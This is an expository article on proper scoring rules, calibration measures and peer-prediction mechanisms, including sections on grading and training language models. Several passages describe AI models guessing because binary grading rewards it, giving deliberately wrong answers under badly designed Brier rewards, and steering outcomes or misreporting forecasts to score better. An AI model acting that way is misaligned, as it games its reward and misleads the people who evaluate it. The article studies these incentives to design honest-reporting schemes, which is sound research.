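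A V-shaped rule encourages effort but sacrifices precision, because it is not strictly proper. A forecaster who has done the research and believes 70% loses nothing by saying 90%. Mixing in some Brier score helps, because the sum of a proper rule and a strictly proper one is strictly proper. With nine parts of the V-shaped payment to one part Brier, the hour of research is still worth 0.184, and exaggerating now lowers the forecaster's expected payment.

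Averaging scores over many questions can greatly weaken the incentive to gather information. Suppose a reviewer must say whether a paper has each of ten possible flaws, each equally likely to be present or absent. Reading the paper will answer one of these questions, but nobody knows in advance which. If the reviewer is paid 1 for each correct answer, averaged over the ten questions, the expected payment is 0.5 without reading and 0.55 with it. If the evaluator scores only the question on which the reviewer is most confident, reading raises the expected payment from 0.5 to 1. This scheme is proper because the maximum of several convex curves is also convex. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* finds that a rule of this type performs well in general and that averaging separate rules can be far from optimal.

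Capping the total score can make it improper even if the score for each task is proper. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) considers adding up the task scores and limiting the sum to the range from zero to the budget, and it designs the task scores to fit that limit. All these designs depend on how informative the research is likely to be. An evaluator who doesn't know this must plan for the worst case. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the quadratic rule (the Brier score, up to scale) is best in some settings of this kind and the logarithmic rule in others.

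### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such grading helps to explain why models hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods, since developers select and train models to do well on these tests. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

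Their remedy is to charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, give zero for "I don't know", and state the rule in the question. A model with chance $p$ of being right gains on average from answering when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which is the same as $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs three points, so only an answer that is more than 75% likely to be right is worth giving. The calculation is the same as the event organiser's, with $t$ in place of the cost of the tent.

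Whether a safety measure appears to help or hurt can depend on how answers are graded. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested a precaution in which the model answered each question twice and replied only if it judged the two answers consistent. When graded on accuracy alone, the precaution lowered all four models' scores, with Grok 4's falling from 0.49 to 0.36. When the same answers were graded with a one-point penalty for errors, the precaution raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.21.

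When the researchers stated the penalty in the prompt, the models abstained more as it increased, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have scored higher by always saying "I don't know".

Smaller models barely respond to the stated penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should have increased abstentions, reduced them by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they didn't have to estimate it, they averaged 0.037 on a scale where ignoring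 the threshold scores 0 and using it perfectly scores 1. A well-designed rule in the prompt has little effect on a model that doesn't act to maximise its score, which is a reason to put the rule into training instead.

### Training models with a Brier term

Training with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has the same flaw as the linear score. *SanSi* (2026) makes this point for a model that assigns probabilities to a set of options and samples its answer from them. The model's expected reward is the probability it assigned to the correct option. If it believes one option is 70% likely to be correct, it does best by assigning that option 100%, so the reward trains it to pick the right answer but not to report its actual confidence.

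Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state both an answer and its confidence $c$, and rewarded it with one point for a correct answer minus the Brier loss on the confidence. A correct answer thus earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one $-c^2$. The same reward comes from applying the penalty test of Kalai and colleagues at every threshold at once. Treat the model as answering whenever $c$ exceeds $t$, and weight each threshold by $2(1-t)$. The totals are then

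$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2.$$

The point for correctness is essential because a language model, unlike a weather forecaster, chooses the answer and so can affect whether it is right. Under the Brier score alone, an answer with a 70% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence has an expected reward of −0.21. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero has a higher reward, 0. With the point for correctness added, an answer with probability $p$ of being right and an honestly stated confidence has an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$. The model then does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence.

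Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its success rate.

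| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other test sets | Calibration error on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy on the training task by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On the other test sets, the error was still large, at 0.21. Asking the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the prompt explains little of the gain. A separate model trained to predict whether the answers were right did almost as well as the Brier-trained model on the training task, with an error of 0.07, and slightly worse elsewhere. In a parallel experiment on mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10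 with almost no change in accuracy.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rewards give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Raising the chance of being right increases the expected reward by $f(c) - g(c)$ per unit of probability. Under a proper rule this difference is smallest at zero confidence, so the designer only has to check that a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there. The reward of Damani and colleagues just passes, because both answers earn 0. Doubling its Brier term fails the test, because a correct answer given with zero confidence then earns −1. The expected reward becomes $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when the model's chance $p$ of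 being right is below one half. On those questions the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. The logarithmic score also fails, because its loss has no limit, but restricting the range of allowed confidences and giving the term a small enough weight can fix this.

When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with Brier or logarithmic rewards that gave no point for correctness, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Doubling the Brier term had the predicted selective effect on a modified set of multi-paragraph questions like those Damani and colleagues used. Compared with training on correctness alone, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. With the single Brier term, accuracy at each level stayed within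 about a percentage point of the accuracy from training on correctness alone.

The incentive did not always determine the outcome. The doubled term left accuracy almost unchanged on one set of mathematics problems and destroyed it on another. A reward that combines Brier-like and logarithmic behaviour passes the test, but it still cut accuracy on the second set's easy problems from 53% to 33%.

Other work varies the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on the same combined reward to train models to reason about distributions of answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) drops numerical confidence and rewards the model for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger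 models.

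## When does the best-scoring forecast stop being the honest one?

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when the forecaster has no influence over the event. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a newspaper that predicts a bank run may help to cause one. McCarthy listed this lack of influence among his assumptions in 1956 (noted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*), and most later work has kept the assumption.

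### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose that announcing a probability $q$ for some event makes its true probability $p = 0.2 + 0.6q$. Only a forecast of 50% comes out right, because it makes the probability exactly 50%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, treat such a *fixed point* as the standard of honesty: it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out. (A *performative* prediction is one that influences what it predicts.)

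The expected Brier loss has two parts, the unpredictability of the event and the squared error of the forecast:

$$p(1-p) + (p-q)^2 = 0.2 + 0.2q - 0.2q^2.$$

| Forecast | Resulting probability | Unpredictability | Squared error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the worst expected score. Calling the event certain adds 0.04 to the penalty for inaccuracy but subtracts 0.09 by making the event easier to predict. The score is easy to game because a forecaster only has to announce a different number.

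When a forecast has less influence on the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is closer to the honest one. Suppose the fixed point is 70% and each extra point of forecast adds only a fifth of a point to the true probability. The best-scoring forecast is then about 77%, while the true probability is 71%. Its expected loss is 0.207, compared with 0.210 for the honest forecast of 70%. In general, unless the best-scoring forecast is 0% or 100%, its error under the Brier score equals the strength of the influence (here 0.2) times the forecast's distance from 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except when it rules out some outcome. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, in which the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

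An event can have several fixed points. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. The Brier score rates 10% and 90% as equally good, although depositors would prefer 10%. Worse, on the curve in that example, the best-scoring forecast is 100%, even though making that forecast leaves a run only about 95% likely.

### Removing the reason to steer

For yes-or-no events, a different proper rule can make the error as small as the evaluator likes. If $G$ is the convex function that generates the rule, the error of the best-scoring forecast is the strength of the influence times $G'(q)/G''(q)$. With $G(q) = e^{Kq}$, that ratio is $1/K$ everywhere. In the first example, $K = 60$ lowers the best-scoring forecast to 52.5%, against a true probability of 51.5%. But the same mistake then loses about 22,000 times as many points near two thirds as near one half. Oesterheld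 and colleagues proved that every rule with errors this small penalizes mistakes this unevenly, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also studies yes-or-no events, adds audits to the model, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. Any single probability is then wrong, but a forecaster can correctly say that there will be a wave without distancing and none with it. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct conditional forecast always exists when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response.

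A forecaster may not report honestly when its forecasts determine which option is chosen, because only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked against an outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) recounts an example by Othman and Sandholm in which one option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker chooses the first option, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic loss is 0.69. If the forecaster claims that the first option succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker chooses the second, and the expected loss falls to 0.56. This halves the decision maker's chance of success, and the false forecast is never tested because the first option isn't tried.

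Hudson's remedy is to give each of two forecasters their own score minus the other's. Steering the decision toward a predictable option then gains neither an advantage, because it helps both equally. The decision maker acts on the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option. Against an honest rival, the false 20% doesn't change the choice, and the forecaster who reports it has a loss of 0.92 on the first option, compared with the rival's 0.69. The main theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and a decision maker may find it hard to ignore the less favourable forecast. In experiments in a toy environment, training on the difference in scores could remove manipulation that a model had already learned. Older remedies have stronger requirements. One has the decision maker choose at random among all the options, including terrible ones. Another rewards the forecaster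 according to how good the outcome is, which requires a full statement of what the decision maker values.

The evaluator could also score only the error $(p-q)^2$ and leave out the outcome's unpredictability. Boeken and colleagues show that an unbiased estimate of this error makes the honest forecast score best again. For instance, if two independent outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$ follow the same forecast, the product $(y_1-q)(y_2-q)$ equals $(p-q)^2$ on average. But a forecast about whether a particular bank will fail has only one outcome, so this estimate can't be computed.

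Whether an AI system forecasts honestly depends on the training method as well as the score. Suppose each round of training fits the forecast to the outcomes that the previous forecast produced, as if those outcomes were fixed. In the first example, a forecast of 100% leads to 80%, then 68%, then 61%, and eventually 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues favour such methods because the methods reach honest forecasts without using the score to choose among fixed points. The starting forecast determines which fixed point is reached. In the bank example, a forecast that starts above 60% ends at 90%, and one that starts below 60% ends at 10%. Hudson warns that a model might still steer events if it learned to search for the forecast with the best expected score.

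### Contests that pay only the winner

A forecaster who can't influence the event may still care about something other than the expected score, like the reviewer in an earlier example who needed 8 points for a bonus. Contests routinely create this problem. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) imagine a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and faces a rival who will say 90%. The better Brier score wins. If the forecaster honestly says 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they believe is 20% likely. Saying 95% raises their chance of winning to 80%, because they then win if the event happens, and it adds only 0.0225 to their expected loss.

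Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games by modelling both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searching for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. According to *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026), with enough contestants the equilibrium forecasts consist entirely of zeros and ones. No single entry then shows what its author believes, but in a symmetric equilibrium the organiser could still learn something from all the entries together, because contestants choose each combination of outcomes with a frequency close to its true probability.

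A long contest helps to separate skill from luck, but it can still reward dishonest forecasts, which many organisers overlook. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that a forecaster who is always off by 10 percentage points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) study a forecaster who knows that each event has a 90% or a 10% chance while everyone else can only say 50%. With 32 or more events, she does better to say 70% and 30%, because moderate forecasts lose less in a run of surprises. With 32 events, this wins her only about one extra contest in 1,200, yet every forecast she publishes is 20 points from what she believes. Monroe and colleagues also proved that two contestants will be roughly honest if both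 think they can win and neither knows much about what the other will say.

This can distort a ranking of AI models even if nobody intends it. If many questions in a test depend on one election, a model that treats the result as certain will score either very well or very badly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the top model in a large field may therefore owe its place to overconfidence and luck.

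Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest without randomness can always make honesty strictly best. Their alternative is a lottery. If $R_i$ is forecaster $i$'s proper score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and there are $n$ contestants, then $i$ wins the prize with probability

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\Big(R_i - \text{the average score of the others}\Big).$$

The others' scores don't depend on forecaster $i$'s report, so $i$ can raise the chance of winning only by raising their own expected score. A forecaster who believes 80% now has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%.

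Using a lottery to keep forecasters honest makes the winner more random. On a single event, nobody's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. For independent events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance then approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but slowly. Suppose the events are close to even odds and one forecaster is always off by 10 percentage points. Over 400 questions, this forecaster would beat a perfect one about 42% of the time, compared with 2% if the prize went to the best total score. The lotteries would need some 40,000 questions to reduce that 42% to 2%.

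### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Evaluators often judge forecasts by *calibration*, which means that rain should fall on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other number. Foster and Hart (2026) explain in *Proper Calibeating* that the Brier loss is the sum of a calibration term and a *refinement* term. The calibration term compares each forecast with how often the event followed it, and the refinement term measures how mixed the outcomes were among days with the same forecast.

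If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, while one who says 10% before dry days and 90% before wet ones has a calibration loss of 0.01. The second forecaster is far more useful, with a total Brier loss of 0.01 against 0.25 for the first, but a calibration score would rank the first higher.

The first forecaster knew that it rains half the time, but calibration doesn't require even that. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who knows nothing can become calibrated on any sequence of weather. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof, which treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the weather and tries to make the forecaster look miscalibrated. If the opponent had to reveal the chance of rain each day, the forecaster could round it to the nearest tenth and, over a long enough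 period, would be calibrated to about that precision. By the minimax theorem, in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who may randomise does as well by committing to a strategy first as by responding to the other's. So some random way of forecasting works against every possible sequence, even when the opponent reveals nothing. The forecaster must randomise, since otherwise the opponent could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and sunshine whenever it wasn't.

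Stricter tests don't help much. An evaluator might check calibration separately on even-numbered days or on days after rain, but an ignorant forecaster can eventually satisfy any countable list of such checks. Sandroni's 2003 theorem covers any test that gives a result after a finite number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass such a test with, say, 95% probability, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it with the same probability. Keeping the test secret makes no difference, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of tests. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) avoids this problem with a test that evaluates the expert's whole theory instead of only the forecasts made along the way.

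These results concern passing and failing. Under the Brier score, the ignorant forecaster still scores worse than an informed one, which is why Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend it as the test of expertise. But an outsider can beat a badly calibrated expert. If it rains on 60% of the days when the expert says 90%, anyone can say 60% on those days and get a better score. The outsider relies on the expert's skill at sorting days, but listeners do get better forecasts.

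### Calibration measures that reward honesty

The Brier score can't entirely replace a calibration measure. Someone who honestly gives 50% for every toss of a fair coin has a loss that stays at 0.25, so you can't tell from the score alone whether the forecasts are calibrated. Researchers have therefore looked for a measure that shrinks toward zero for calibrated forecasts, stays above zero for miscalibrated ones, and is truthful, which here means that honest forecasts have the lowest expected error.

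*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) found that existing calibration measures fail badly at rewarding honest forecasts. Its example repeats a block of three days: the first is equally likely to be wet or dry, the second is certainly dry and the third is certainly wet. An honest forecaster gives the chance of rain as 50%, 0% and 100%. Rain usually won't fall on exactly half of the 50% days, so over 300 days the usual calibration error averages about 0.013. A strategic forecaster can reduce it to zero by also saying 50% on the dry day if the first day was wet, or on the wet day if the first was dry. Exactly half of the days with a 50% forecast are then wet. This removes only a tiny calibration error, but it gives the public a useless forecast on one day in three and doubles the Brier loss from 0.083 to 0.167.

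They solve this by measuring the error on a random selection of the days. Forecasters then can't tell which imbalances will count, and honest forecasts have an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

When all the forecasts are due before any outcome is known, exact truthfulness is possible. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show first how easy the older measures are to game: replacing every forecast with the average of them all never increases the error. Their own measure picks a random cut-off and splits the $T$ forecasts into those below it and those above. In each group it adds up the differences between forecasts $r_t$ and outcomes, then squares the total. The measure is the sum of the two squares, divided by $T^2$ and averaged over cut-offs. If $p_t$ is the true probability, the expected value for a given cut-off is

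$$\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{\text{groups}}\Big(\sum_{t \in \text{group}} (r_t - p_t)\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t} p_t(1-p_t).$$

The first term is zero for honest forecasts. The second is chance variation, which no report can change because the variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however they are grouped. Older measures divide by the size of each group or use absolute values, so the noise grows with the number of groups and a forecaster scores better by lumping different cases together.

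This measure can't be gamed, but it barely penalises a lazy forecast. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, always saying 50% has an expected error only about 4% higher than reporting the true probabilities. The choice of measure can still matter in practice. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more than two outcomes and tested it on image classifiers. Changing the number of groups from 2,000 to 5 reversed the apparent relation between calibration and predictive quality under a standard calibration error, but not under the truthful versions.

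Qiao and Zhao (2025) prove in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that when forecasts come one day at a time, a measure that limits the losses of anyone who acts on them can't also be close to truthful in every case. This conflict largely disappears if a little random noise blurs the true probabilities.

Even without that extra demand, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that exact truthfulness is impossible. Suppose 30 days with a 50% chance of rain are followed by 30 days of certain rain, and the first 30 all happen to be dry. An honest forecaster has now said 50% thirty times without any rain, which looks terrible. If the forecaster keeps saying 50% through the wet month, the record will look perfect, because it will have rained on half of the 60 days. A measure that ignores the order of the days has to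 reward this, and a longer argument covers measures that take order into account. But the first 30 days would all be dry only about once in a billion tries. The paper also shows that subtracting an allowance for chance error and adding a small Brier term can make the gain from any such strategy shrink almost exponentially with the number of days.

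## When nobody knows the right answer, why does distorting a report lower its score?

A proper scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome, such as tomorrow's weather. Nobody can look up whether a paper was good, so an evaluator can only compare a reviewer's verdict with somebody else's. The simplest way is to reward agreement, but this gives reviewers with unusual opinions a reason to hide them.

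*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) scores each rater by using a second rater's report as the outcome. Raters report only what they observed. The evaluator works out what the first rater's report implies about the second's, then scores this implied forecast with a proper scoring rule.

In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A buyer has an 85% chance of a good experience if the quality is high and a 45% chance if it is low. Someone who has a bad experience should estimate a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If the evaluator rewarded agreement with the next buyer, this person would do better to say "good". The new scheme instead treats a report of "bad" as a 54% forecast that the next buyer will have a good experience, and a report of "good" as a 71% forecast. Since this person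 believes the chance is 54%, an honest report has the lower expected logarithmic loss, 0.69 against about 0.75.

Honesty is thus an equilibrium, but the evaluator has to know all these probabilities in advance. As under payment for agreement, buyers score higher if they all say "good" whatever happens. Each then loses 0.34 points, compared with an average loss of 0.63 when everyone is honest, and no buyer gains by being the only one to answer differently.

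Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, works without knowing the probabilities. It asks each person for an answer and for a forecast of how everyone else will answer, and it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people forecast. As Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) explain in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, the score for an answer is the logarithm of

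$$\frac{\text{share of people who gave that answer}}{\text{share that a randomly chosen peer forecast}}.$$

In the product example, buyers with good experiences forecast 29% bad reports, and buyers with bad experiences forecast 46%. Someone with a bad experience therefore thinks that other people, on average, underestimate how common bad experiences are. In a very large group, this person expects 0.15 points for an honest answer and −0.19 for a dishonest one. A separate logarithmic score rewards honest forecasts. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher average score for the answers, but his proof assumes infinitely many people with the same prior beliefs.

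### Scoring the information that two reports share

Kong and Schoenebeck showed that when everyone is honest, both schemes reward people for the information their reports give about other people's reports. (For the scheme of Miller and colleagues, this requires subtracting a term that the rater can't influence.) Kong and Schoenebeck then proposed rewarding that information directly.

Take the two graders from the first section, who agreed 80% of the time, and let them review papers. Both say "good" about 40% of the papers, both say "bad" about another 40%, and the two kinds of disagreement account for 10% each. If their verdicts were unrelated, and each still said "good" half the time, all four combinations would have a probability of 25%. *f-mutual information* measures how far the actual probabilities are from the unrelated ones:

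$$I_f(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y)\; f\!\left(\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right).$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the two reports, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. When the reports are unrelated, every ratio is 1 and the total is zero. Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure. Choosing $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}|t-1|$ gives the *total-variation* version, which is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of probabilities. Each of the four gaps here is 0.15, so the score is 0.30. (Kong and Schoenebeck leave out the half, which doubles the figure.)

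Their *mutual information paradigm* pays each reviewer the mutual information between their own report and that of a randomly chosen peer. Suppose that one reviewer wants to please authors and reports half of the papers she thinks bad as good. The probabilities change as follows:

| | Other says "good" | Other says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| She says "good" | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.10 → 0.30 |
| She says "bad" | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.40 → 0.20 |

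Agreement falls from 80% to 65%. She now says "good" 75% of the time, so if the verdicts were unrelated, each cell in the top row would have a probability of 0.375 and each cell in the bottom row 0.125. The four gaps shrink to 0.075 each, and the score falls to 0.15.

### Why garbling can't raise the score

The data processing inequality guarantees that no garbling can raise this score. The proof tracks how garbling changes the ratio in the formula, $r(x,y) = p(x,y)/\big(p(x)p(y)\big)$. With honest reports, the ratio is 1.6 where the reviewers agree and 0.4 where they disagree. After the distortion, the first reviewer liked only two thirds of the papers she calls good, so the new ratio for "both say good" is $\frac{2}{3}(1.6) + \frac{1}{3}(0.4) = 1.2$.

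In general, let a garbling turn signal $x$ into report $x'$ with probability $M(x'|x)$. Each new ratio is then an average of old ones:

$$r'(x',y) = \sum_x w(x|x')\, r(x,y), \qquad w(x|x') = \frac{M(x'|x)\,p(x)}{p(x')}.$$

The weight $w(x|x')$ is the probability that the signal was $x$, given that the report is $x'$. Because $f$ is convex, its value at an average is no more than the average of its values, so $f(r')$ is at most the weighted average of the old $f(r)$. Multiplying by $p(x')p(y)$ and adding up over all the combinations gives

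$$I_f(X';Y) \le I_f(X;Y).$$

A relabelling leaves the score unchanged, because every report still comes from a single signal and there is nothing to average.

The size of the penalty depends on $f$. The reviewer's distortion halves the total-variation score but cuts Shannon's mutual information by two thirds, from 0.193 to 0.063 nats. The total-variation score can even stay the same when information is lost, because $\tfrac{1}{2}|t-1|$ is a straight line on each side of $t=1$. Suppose the first reviewer finds half of her good papers merely good and the other half excellent, and the second reviewer likes 70% of the merely good ones and 90% of the excellent ones. If the first reviewer reports them all as "good", the total-variation score stays at 0.30, while Shannon's measure falls from 0.209 to 0.193 nats.

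Kong and Schoenebeck therefore guarantee a strict loss only when $f$ is strictly convex and no two combinations of signals have the same ratio. Garbling can lower the score even when these conditions fail. In the two-verdict example, both kinds of agreement have a ratio of 1.6, but any garbling averages 1.6 with 0.4, which lowers the total-variation score too.

### Why honesty is best whatever the others do

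Nothing in the proof requires the other reviewer to be honest. The inequality holds for whatever reports $Y$ the other reviewer sends, as long as the first reviewer's only clue to them is her own signal. The total-variation scores in the example are:

| First reviewer's strategy | Other is honest | Other reports half of bad as good | Other always says "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
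| Reports half of bad as good | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Always says "good" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every verdict | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |

No strategy beats honesty in any column, so the paradigm is dominantly truthful. Since $I_f$ is symmetric in the two reports, the inequality also applies to garbling by the other reviewer. The pair can't exceed 0.30 even if they coordinate their garbling, so they no longer gain by both ignoring the work. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that when any honest reviewer starts to distort, nobody's expected score goes up.

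To compute these scores, the evaluator needs probabilities, which a single pair of verdicts doesn't reveal. Kong and Schoenebeck have both reviewers judge a long list of papers, and the evaluator counts how often each combination of verdicts occurs. They assume that the papers look alike before anyone reads them and that each reviewer receives them in a random order. A reviewer who is honest about some papers and careless about others then produces the same statistics as one who decides at random, for each paper, whether to be careless. With infinitely many papers, the counts give the exact probabilities, so the evaluator doesn't need to know beforehand how often reviewers like papers or agree. With finitely many, the evaluator can only estimate the scores, and Schoenebeck and Yu note in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that plugging the observed frequencies into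 the formula gives a biased estimate.

An earlier scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) needs only a few papers if there are just two possible verdicts. A reviewer's score is how often the two reviewers agree on the same paper, minus how often their verdicts on *different* papers agree. Honest reviewers score 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on average. A reviewer who reports half of the bad papers as good scores 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15, and if both reviewers always say "good", they score 1 − 1 = 0. These match the total-variation scores. But if the other reviewer reverses every verdict, an honest reviewer scores −0.30 and one who also reverses every verdict scores 0.30, so the scheme is truthful but not dominantly truthful.

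Dominant truthfulness concerns what reviewers say about papers they have read, but reading takes effort. A reviewer who never reads scores zero, since her verdicts are unrelated to anyone else's. Kong and Schoenebeck showed that a reviewer can always do at least as well by reading all the papers or none of them as by reading some and guessing on the rest. Which is better depends on the other reviewers. If half of them are honest and half don't read, an honest reviewer's expected score falls from 0.30 to 0.15. If she would give up 0.20 points to avoid the effort of reading, she will stop reading too.

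### A score built from proper scoring rules

Kong and Schoenebeck also built a second family of measures, *Bregman mutual information*, from proper scoring rules. These measure how much knowing the first reviewer's report improves the best forecast of the other reviewer's verdict. The calculation is the same as for the reward for research in the section on forecasting, with a peer's verdict in place of the weather. Under the Brier score, an honest verdict lowers the expected loss by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16, while the distorted verdict lowers it by only 0.03. Under the logarithmic score, the improvement equals Shannon's mutual information.

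Garbling your own report can't raise the gain, because a forecaster with less information can't forecast better. Honest reporting is therefore again a dominant strategy. But garbling by the other reviewer can raise the gain, by making the verdict easier to predict. Suppose there are four equally common grades, and the two reviewers always agree on whether a paper belongs in the top or bottom half but otherwise grade at random. If both report their full grades, knowing one grade reduces the Brier loss in predicting the other, summed over all four grades, by 0.25. If both report only one grade for each half, the reduction is 0.50. Neither reviewer gains by switching to the coarser reports alone, but both gain if they switch together.

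### Relabelling earns full marks

A reviewer who reverses every verdict still scores 0.30. She now agrees with her colleague only 20% of the time, but reliable disagreement raises mutual information as much as reliable agreement does. An editor who doesn't know about the reversal will accept the papers she thought bad, so a reviewer who wants that outcome can get it without lowering her score.

Kong and Schoenebeck proved that no scheme can rule this out if it is truthful and starts with no knowledge of the prior, meaning the probabilities of the reviewers' signals. Imagine a field in which reviewers like 70% of the papers and a mirror-image field in which they dislike 70%. Honest reviewers in the first field and reviewers who reverse every verdict in the second send the same reports with the same probabilities. A scheme that sees only reports must give both groups the same average score.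 Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the average scores for honesty in the two fields, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ those for reversal. If honesty always scored strictly higher, then

$$H_1 > R_1 = H_2 > R_2 = H_1,$$

which is impossible.

Knowing the prior would be enough for these two fields, since an evaluator who expected 70% of verdicts to be favourable would notice if 70% were unfavourable. It would not help in the two-reviewer example, where good and bad verdicts are equally common, so the evaluator would see the same pattern if they were swapped. The evaluator there needs outside evidence, such as a few papers whose quality is already known.

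Kong and Schoenebeck think the exception matters little in practice, because relabelling seems unnatural and risky and takes as much effort as reporting honestly. This argument is persuasive for reviewers who care only about their scores, but less so for a reviewer who wants a rival's paper rejected.

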